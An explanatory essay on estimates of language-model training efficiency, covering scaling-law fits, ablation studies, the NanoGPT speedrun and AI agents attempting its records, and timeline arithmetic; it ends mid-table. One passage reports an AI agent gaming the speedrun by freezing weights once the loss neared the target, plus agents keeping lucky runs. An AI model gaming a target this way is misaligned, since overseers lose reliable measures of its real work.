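A single language model can do many kinds of work, unlike a classical algorithm or a Go program, and forecasters now rely more on the training efficiency of language models than on that of any other method. They usually quote an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain over about ten years. When researchers later tried to identify the inventions behind this gain, they could find less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

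### The eight-month estimate

The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied Erdil and Besiroglu's method for image classifiers to text. They gathered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and had the necessary data for about 230. They kept at most three from any one paper, which removed about 50 of the 230.

The study measures how well each model predicts a fixed set of texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a long-established collection of English. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e³, or about 20, equally likely tokens.

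Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law and added a term for time:

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × years) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × years)

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the fit determines the values of the other letters. The time terms represent better methods, as in the image study. Here they treat those improvements as if newer models had more weights and more training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two gains multiply. If effective size and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

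The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Ho used updated data to calculate a much wider interval, from a 1.5-fold to 64-fold gain per year, or a doubling time of 2 to 20 months. The central estimate stayed at about threefold a year. Ho also mentions a bug in the original code, which barely affected the numbers, and calls Whitfill's objection about selection bias "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

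The total of 22,000 is even less certain than the annual rate. Ten years of progress at the two ends of the original interval would give gains of 380-fold and 17 million-fold.

The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason. It also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula, including some in which the exponents could differ between network designs or change over time. Those versions predicted new data almost as well as the one they chose, so the researchers could not tell from their data whether the gains depend on scale.

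### Small gains from most components

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to bring its loss down to 5.3, the lowest value that every version could reach.

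| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each block of the network | normalizing them after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | sinusoidal encoding, as in the first Transformer | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU, an older function | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | two other schedules | under 1.05× |

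If these gains simply multiplied, a Transformer with four older components would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The team compares this to a Model T engine, which might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Replacing a single part of a modern system therefore overstates what that part contributed. The same effect may help explain why the separate gains for image classifiers multiplied to five times the actual total.

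The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at the same threshold. For innovations they could not test, the researchers took estimates from other studies. The estimated gains were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), up to 3-fold for better datasets, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

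### How one invention can be worth 7 times or 340 times

The ablations used about 10¹⁵ operations, roughly ten million times less than a notable model in 2023. To see whether the gains change with scale, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design. With C as the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 as the loss that no model can avoid, the curves are

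LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for a Transformer. The next table shows how much compute a Transformer needs to match an LSTM, calculated from the two formulas with their rounded coefficients.

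| Compute used by the LSTM | Its avoidable loss | Compute the Transformer needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7× |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.12 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49× |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340× |

Every row compares the same two network designs, but the gain from the Transformer is scale-dependent. A comparison using only small models would show a sevenfold improvement, while one using a million times more compute would show a 340-fold improvement. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ operations.

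The gain is larger if the comparison starts from the newer design. A Transformer trained with 10²² operations reaches an avoidable loss of 0.78. By the formula, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match it, roughly 3,000 times as many. The two definitions of algorithmic progress described for image classifiers therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of about ten, even for the same two methods and the same 10²² operations.

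Some improvements instead save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The team also trained a "retro" Transformer with the four older components, and its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Switching from AdamW to SGD also made little difference to the exponent.

The researchers found one other gain that depends on scale, which came from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training data. Under a rule published in 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, developers with ten times as much compute would use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that weights and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan scaling had worked well at the sizes its developers tested, but its error compounds as models grow. By the team's formula, the correction saves almost no compute at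 10¹⁹ operations, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.4 at 10²² and about 46 at 10²⁵. The calculation assumes that developers followed each rule, which is unclear for many models.

### Rebuilding the total

These changes account for a gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM when the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level the team uses for 2023. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the gain in the table is proportional to its logarithm.

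| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |

The estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the reconstructed gain of 3,360. The team suggests that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could account for the difference. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months.

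The exponents affect the total most. If the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the study extrapolated to 10²³ operations and, as Epoch AI reports, found a gain of over 20,000-fold, nearly the whole 22,000-fold estimate. The match was this close partly because the researchers chose that scale.

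The LSTM baseline is another weakness. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well but have done very little work on scaling up LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also cite mixed evidence. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, while other studies found that changing the network design or the training rule hardly affects the scaling exponents. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size.

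### Progress without new inventions

If most of the gain depends on scale, the measured rate depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice theirs.

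*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses this result to argue that the eight-month halving is mostly an artifact of the method. Its author imagines a field that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then only trains larger models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, Ho's method would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over that period, even though they had not changed since the switch. The author thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the learning algorithm have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

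That figure is an informed guess by someone who admits having no experience training language models. One commenter listed many techniques that recent Chinese models use but the MIT experiments did not cover, and credited one of them, the Muon optimizer, with a roughly twofold gain. A member of the MIT team replied that their study deliberately stopped in 2023, before Muon and several other techniques came into use.

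Another commenter doubted that Ho's method makes the mistake in the thought experiment, because the data include many Transformers from different years. If later ones were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. This is right in principle, but compute grew steadily over the same years, so it is hard to separate the effects of compute and time in these data.

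A larger saving at a larger scale is real, but it is a mistake to treat it as a rate of invention and expect it to continue when compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict future progress. It also means that developers with little compute gained much less. The MIT team estimates that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithmic efficiency may have grown only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies for hardware over ten years.

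*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also disputes that other estimates confirm the eight-month figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months, but his figure may include engineering work that Ho's leaves out. Inference prices, which gave the 7.6-month estimate described earlier, depend heavily on distillation into smaller models.

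Combining such engineering gains with hardware growth can count the same improvement twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their capacity. The company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the full growth in chips, it overstates its effective compute by half.

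### Faster rates among recent models

Estimates from newer models are higher. Epoch AI derived its sixfold annual gain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) from capability scores like those in its index, rather than from loss on old texts. It assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. They then measured how fast b rose among the leading models. The annual gain is e raised to the power of b's yearly rise divided by k. With the averages over the three families, this is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

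| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Annual gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

Llama 3.1 gives a much faster rate because its larger versions outperformed its smaller ones by less. If compute helps less, better software must account for more of the progress. Epoch AI is suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so the full range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that k never changes, which rules out scale-dependent gains in advance. Epoch AI acknowledges this assumption and says it lacked the data to test it.

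A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, estimated a related quantity, catch-up progress, at 16- to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each of a dozen thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new record for the least training compute. The median slope was a 16-fold gain per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

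In one comparison behind these figures, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series outperformed a larger Qwen2.5 model from seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute. That pace corresponds to a 40-fold efficiency gain per year.

The individual slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Short intervals cause part of this spread, as they did for image classifiers and Go. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

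A critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers had reportedly used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them looked like a great advance. It is easier to catch up with an inefficient leader than an efficient one, and a single rate describes neither case well. The MIRI researcher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold, while the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic conceded the point about the two models but still considered a method with such scattered results unreliable.

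The critic's other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and some models may have seen the questions in training. Many newer models are also reasoning models, which replace some training compute with inference compute. All three make catch-up progress look faster than it is. The researcher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

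### Better data

Ho gives a reason to doubt that new algorithms could produce such rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, but the two networks look too similar to explain a gain that large. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, an argument he credits to Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now select and process their data heavily and add synthetic text written by other models for the tasks they care about.

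Learning from another model can save a lot of compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. This counts as a gain of more than 30-fold only if the teacher's own training is excluded, as it is in most estimates. A company that wants to exceed the best existing model has no such teacher, so catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier.

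Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, updating the data from 2019 to 2025 brought a 12-fold gain, and updating the recipe brought a 3.7-fold gain. The baseline was GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so the recipe figure leaves out the move to the Transformer, the largest change in the MIT reconstruction.

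When Patel and Han measured both changes together, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is again less than the product of the two separate gains, which is 44.

The benefit of newer data also depends on the test. A 2020 dataset called the Pile did worse than its 2019 predecessor, probably because its scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code did not help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to also learn from lower-quality text. Most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same web crawl, which they say limits this source of gains. They did not test synthetic data or new material from human experts.

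Better data explains the recent benchmark estimates more easily than it explains the 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues measured that gain by how well models predict fixed texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Training data that improves a model's ability to solve mathematical problems does not necessarily make those texts easier to predict. Scale-dependent gains better explain the 22,000-fold gain, but they fit the newest progress less well because capabilities improved in the year before Ho's post without much growth in training compute, as he points out.

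Ho is not sure that either explanation accounts for the numbers. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data but still found very fast progress. Beren also saw signs in 2025, including reinforcement learning and new network designs at DeepSeek and Google, that algorithms were starting to contribute more than in the previous few years.

### How well anyone knows the rate

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual gain | Range |
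|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | loss on fixed texts, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (updated) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | known inventions against an LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (exponents varied by 25%) |
| Epoch AI | capability scores of leading models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI researcher | catch-up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (overall estimate) |
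| Patel and Han | small models on easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

These estimates measure different things, so averaging them would not give a better one. The two narrow ranges are no more reliable than the others for the field as a whole. Patel and Han's range covers only the noise in one small experiment, and the range for the MIT reconstruction comes from varying only one of its assumptions.

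Most of the evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year in leading models. Epoch AI also estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Ho's best guess is that efficiency across all training, including post-training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He cautions that these numbers are rough and might change from one day to the next. The interval corresponds to doubling times from 12 months down to about 2, and to gains over three years from 8-fold to 125,000-fold.

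## Training-speed records: a fixed task as a gauge of research

Estimates of how quickly language-model efficiency improves disagree partly because researchers have to infer the rate from models that companies built for other purposes. A speed record is a more direct measurement. Contest organizers fix a dataset, a target score and a machine, and entrants try to train a network to that score in the least time. Since the machine stays the same, better hardware cannot contribute to the gain.

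In DAWNBench, a forerunner held in 2018, the price of training an ImageNet classifier fell 184-fold. Entrants could choose their own hardware, so the headline results reflect both better chips and better methods. On a single type of machine, Google's Cloud TPU v2, training time fell from 12 hours 30 minutes to 2 hours 44 minutes, a factor of only 4.6. The last halving of that time came from training on small images before larger ones and from a better schedule for the size of the training steps.

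### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun, the best-documented contest of this kind. Entrants train a language model on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, is at most 3.28. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens. Entrants can change the network and the training procedure but not the text. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

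The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others set the first record in May 2024, with a 45-minute run that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That version has 124 million weights. The table shows some of the largest improvements since then.

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes before and after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | better step size, rotary encoding of position | 45 → 31.4 | 30% |
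| 3 | October 2024 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights | 31.4 → 24.9 | 21% |
| 5 | October 2024 | several newer design choices, such as a different function inside each layer | 22.3 → 15.2 | 32% |
| 7 | October 2024 | newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the network | 13.1 → 12.0 | 8% |
| 9 | November 2024 | more connections that skip layers, a limit on the size of outputs | 10.8 → 8.2 | 24% |
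| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention, a tool for linking each token efficiently to selected earlier ones | 7.2 → 5.03 | 30% |
| 19 | January 2025 | 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer, two smaller changes | 3.4 → 3.14 | 8% |

Later changes saved seconds rather than minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 that each saved between half a second and four seconds. By rough estimates, ten changes to the learning method saved 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved 9. By April 2026 contributors had set 82 records. METR (2026) puts the total speedup at 33-fold, which implies a time of about 82 seconds.

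Speed doubled every 4.6 months on average over the whole contest, but the pace of improvement dropped sharply along the way. By 16 January 2025, less than eight months after the start, the record was just under three minutes, 15 times faster than the first run, which gives a doubling time of about two months. Over the next 15 months, speed rose only another 2.2-fold, a doubling time of 13 months.

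Muon is the contest's best-known invention. At each training step, the computer works out a matrix of proposed changes, G, for each weight matrix. Mathematically, G is a combination of separate directions of change, each with its own strength, and a few strong directions can drown out the rest. Muon gives all of them roughly equal strength. An exact calculation would take too long, so Muon instead applies a short series of matrix multiplications five times. Each round changes every strength s as follows:

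new s = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

For a weak direction, s rises from 0.1 to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan found that this remaining variation hardly matters. He reports that Muon needs about two-thirds as much training data as Adam, the usual rule, and adds less than 2% to the running time.

### Catching up with published research

Most of the early speedup came from ideas that already existed. With help from an AI coding tool, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were based on inventions.

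The later gains also took more work. METR estimates that each 1% of speedup cost about $200 of contributors' time before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. The early estimate leaves out the years of research behind the borrowed ideas.

Over the period of the contest, training became about six times faster each year. Hans Gundlach of the MIT team, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, instead treats the contest as a record of progress since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. Spread over seven years, the gain of about 30-fold is only 1.6-fold a year. This lower rate is the better guide to how fast researchers find the techniques used in the contest, because the higher one mostly reflects how fast contributors could collect and combine them.

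Gundlach also had AI models estimate the number of operations behind each record. Nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and other improvements contributed only about 1.1-fold. The 1.1-fold must be a net figure, since the PyTorch upgrade alone brought almost that much. Some changes probably offset part of the engineering gains by leaving the chips less busy. Even so, the speedup differs from WaveNet's, which came mostly from using the chip more fully.

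One reason is that the contest started from efficient code. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* quotes an early description of the 45-minute run as a "hardware-optimized" GPT-2 with better training data. The contest therefore leaves out any gains those two changes had already brought since 2019. Estimates that include them vary widely. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold improvement in training time on fixed hardware, and Gundlach's of about a 75-fold improvement in cost.

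### Nanochat and the 600-fold fall in cost

Karpathy has also measured progress since 2019 in dollars. His program nanochat trains a model to match the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) calculates that OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices over 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 nanochat passed GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks, after about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving every nine months.

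Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not divide the gain among them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a split that multiplies to 600, though its author presents it only as a plausible example. The reported figures allow a partial check, because

cost = operations ÷ (share of the chips' capacity in use × operations per dollar at full capacity)

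A guide to nanochat on the documentation site Mintlify gives 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations for a three-hour run. For GPT-2, Gundlach uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens, which implies 6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion, or 9 × 10²⁰ operations, about 21 times as many. At full capacity, an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and cost Karpathy $3 an hour, while a TPU v3 device performed 420 trillion for $8, so a dollar bought 6.3 times as many operations on the H100. The remaining factor of 4.5 must come from using more of the chips' capacity, about 50% instead of 11%.

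| Source of the saving | Example split | Calculated from reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 6.3× |
| Fuller use of the chips and similar optimizations | 2.5× | 4.5× |
| Fewer operations | 40× (methods 5×, data 8×) | 21× |

The hardware factor is fairly secure. Gundlach puts it at about 11, but he uses a peak speed for the H100 that ordinary 16-bit training cannot reach. The other two factors are much less certain, because OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training data, and Gundlach thinks his figure could be three times too high or too low. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the example split's author, argues that the share of capacity in use has varied less than twofold among large training runs over six years. If that share only doubled between GPT-2 and nanochat, the number of operations fell about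 47-fold.

Nobody has tested how much of this saving came from data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on a selection of educational pages. Gundlach suspects that better text is worth only a factor of two to four at a fixed amount of data. He thinks developers gained more by choosing the right amount of text and not repeating it many times. Educational text may be especially useful for CORE, which tests knowledge and reasoning, so the saving could be smaller for a threshold on another test.

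The cost has apparently fallen further since January. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, a software company's blog post, gives 1.65 hours and $48, about 1/900 of the original cost. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because 1.65 hours at Karpathy's price would cost $40.

### Larger models and other targets

Speedrun techniques are useful evidence about AI progress only if they also help larger models. Jordan tested this in October 2024 by using the speedrun code to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version at the time. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, while the small model had become 3.4 to 3.8 times faster to train by the same date. The two tests used different thresholds, but Gundlach also finds slightly larger gains in the smaller models.

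Some techniques transferred much better than others. METR notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large language models, adopted Muon. Jordan considers other techniques unlikely to work at scale, including the limit on the size of outputs. Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, but some speedrun techniques did not work in nanochat. He also found that settings he had tuned on small models did not carry over to larger ones.

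Q Labs, which runs a training contest with separate tracks for different compute budgets, likewise reports that entrants' approaches vary significantly with the budget. Testing only a small fixed model can also make progress look too slow, because some gains grow with scale, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

Contributors can also improve a record time in ways that are useless outside the contest. One early trick was a software setting that added about 25 minutes of preparation and saved about 3 seconds of training. The clock started only after the preparation, so the setting improved the record even though the whole job took longer. Jordan banned it after record 21.

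Tuning to the exact target is harder to prevent. In METR's experiments, one AI agent stopped updating part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in reaching the target loss of 3.28, but anyone who wanted a better model would have to start updating those weights again. The speedrun's maintainer told METR he would reject the change as too brittle, though he considered the underlying technique reasonable.

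Random variation adds to the problem, because an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will often select a lucky run. METR reran the apparent improvements of two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that the final versions they produced were no faster than the starting point.

### AI agents as contestants

Contributors documented each step, so the speedrun can also test whether AI systems can do the same research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents to reproduce each record starting from the previous one. Agents using leading reasoning models of the time, such as R1 and o3-mini, did not match the human speedups, even when given descriptions of the exact code changes.

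Within a year, AI systems had contributed to new records. Four official records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an agent alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) reports that the Aster system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving how the program uses memory. This 1.6% gain was larger than those of two earlier systems, Locus (0.9%) and Hiverge (1.3%). Another system, Station, found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months.

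METR rates the ideas behind all four records as shallow or moderate, but most of the recent human contributions were similar. METR doesn't know how much compute the agents used, how many of their attempts failed, or how closely people directed the agents.

A larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), gives some of this information. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for about two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They could change only the weight-update rule and related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, they reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 steps of the best human entry.

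The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they relied heavily on ideas that people had recently posted. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work and sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Prime Intellect calls the results a lower bound because its setup was improvised.

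METR's July study compared agents with people by cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for AI use and computing, and started them from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
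|---|---|---|
| Speedup that held up when METR repeated the runs | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of that speedup the maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 for a 1% gain | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends heavily on how long the human work took, which METR could estimate only roughly. Its main evidence is two contributors' recollection of spending about 140 hours on six records that brought a total gain of 9.8%. The agents' speedups are more reliable but small, each worth one or two typical human contributions in a contest that took people an estimated 1,650 hours. METR tested agents working alone, though, and people who use agents as assistants might progress much faster.

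Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports that a newer automated research system, from the company Recursive Superintelligence, achieved the best results so far on the speedrun and two other benchmarks. But records are becoming harder to interpret as a measure of research ability. In a July 2026 talk, *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch suggested training AI models on speedruns, with a reward for beating the last record. A model trained this way could do well on the speedrun without being equally good at other research. METR points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they already train on NanoGPT.

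### A 52-fold speedup without a twofold acceleration

Anthropic uses a related task to test its own models. It gives a model code that trains an AI system and measures how much faster the code runs after the model has worked on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

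In September 2026, however, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. Both findings can be true, because the first compares two versions of one program, while the second concerns the pace of all the company's research.

The size of a speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original program left. A person who could keep quadrupling the speed every four to eight hours would reach 52-fold in 11 to 23 hours. Later gains are usually harder to find, so a person would probably take longer or never get there. Still, the 52-fold speedup is equivalent to a limited amount of human work on code that was easy to improve. On the NanoGPT record, which people had already been improving for almost two years, METR's best agent found a gain of about 1.5%.

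Research also involves choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and deciding what the results mean. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part has a limited effect on the whole. If optimizing code took 20% of a research project's time and AI reduced that to zero, the project would go only 1.25 times as fast. To double the overall pace, AI would have to remove half of the total time, which includes experiment running time.

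Other measures of Anthropic's work also show smaller effects as they cover more of the research process. METR cites the company's reports on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. Engineers added about eight times as many lines of code to the company's software, but staff estimated their productivity had risen about fourfold. METR urges caution with both figures, since more code may not mean more research and people may misjudge their own productivity.

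The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in 11 months corresponds to a doubling time of 2.7 months. That figure measures how fast Anthropic's models improved at one exercise, and using it as a rate of AI progress would repeat the mistake of extrapolating from WaveNet. A more relevant figure comes from METR's autumn review of Anthropic, which found that the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks had nearly doubled. Even this finding does not contradict the system card, because more computing power and staff could have caused part of the acceleration.

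## Timeline forecasts that take an efficiency rate as an input

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive usually require an estimate of how fast methods improve. For years the best estimates came from single methods, and several forecasts used rates from image classification. Those rates turned out lower than most later estimates for language models, although critics had warned that using them would exaggerate progress.

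### From image classifiers to all of machine learning

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong, extrapolates from the 16-month doubling time for image classifiers. If machine learning in general improved at that rate, the gain by the end of the decade would be about 160-fold. The essay also lists faster gains in translation and Go, and notes that a new architecture can bring a sudden leap. It therefore estimates a gain of 100-fold to 1,000-fold by 2030.

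The essay multiplies this by a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in budgets and an 8- to 13-fold improvement in hardware. The leading systems of 2030 would then have 800,000 to 130 million times the effective compute of those in 2020. For comparison, the essay cites a rough extrapolation by Gwern, in which GPT-3 would need 2.2 million times as much compute to predict text as well as a person does.

One commenter objected that researchers can always speed up a task once someone has solved it, because they already know what a good solution looks like, and that such speedups may not carry over to unsolved tasks. The author asked whether this meant the evidence for exponential progress was cherry-picked. The commenter said yes, and added that even a broad list of benchmarks would be a biased sample because it consists of problems that hundreds of people compete to solve. The author promised to put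 less weight on algorithmic progress, and the essay now includes the note "I feel less confident and bullish about algorithmic progress now."

The commenter was right about how the examples were selected, but that did not make the forecast too high. A gain of 100 to 1,000 times in ten years is 1.6 to 2 times a year, while the central estimate for language models is about 3 times a year. The commenter also thought that the world of 2020 had little more AI-powered technology than the 1980s, which suggests a general pessimism about AI.

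### From a rate to a date

The arithmetic behind such forecasts is short. If a target needs a given multiple of today's effective compute, and both growth rates stay constant, then

years = ln(multiple needed) / ln(yearly growth in physical compute × yearly efficiency gain)

Suppose the target requires a million times today's effective compute and physical compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, it grows 1.68-fold a year, and effective compute reaches the target in ln(1,000,000) / ln(5 × 1.68) = 6.5 years. The table also gives results for an easier and a harder target.

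| Yearly efficiency gain | Target: 1,000× | Target: 1 million× | Target: 1 trillion× |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 17.2 years |
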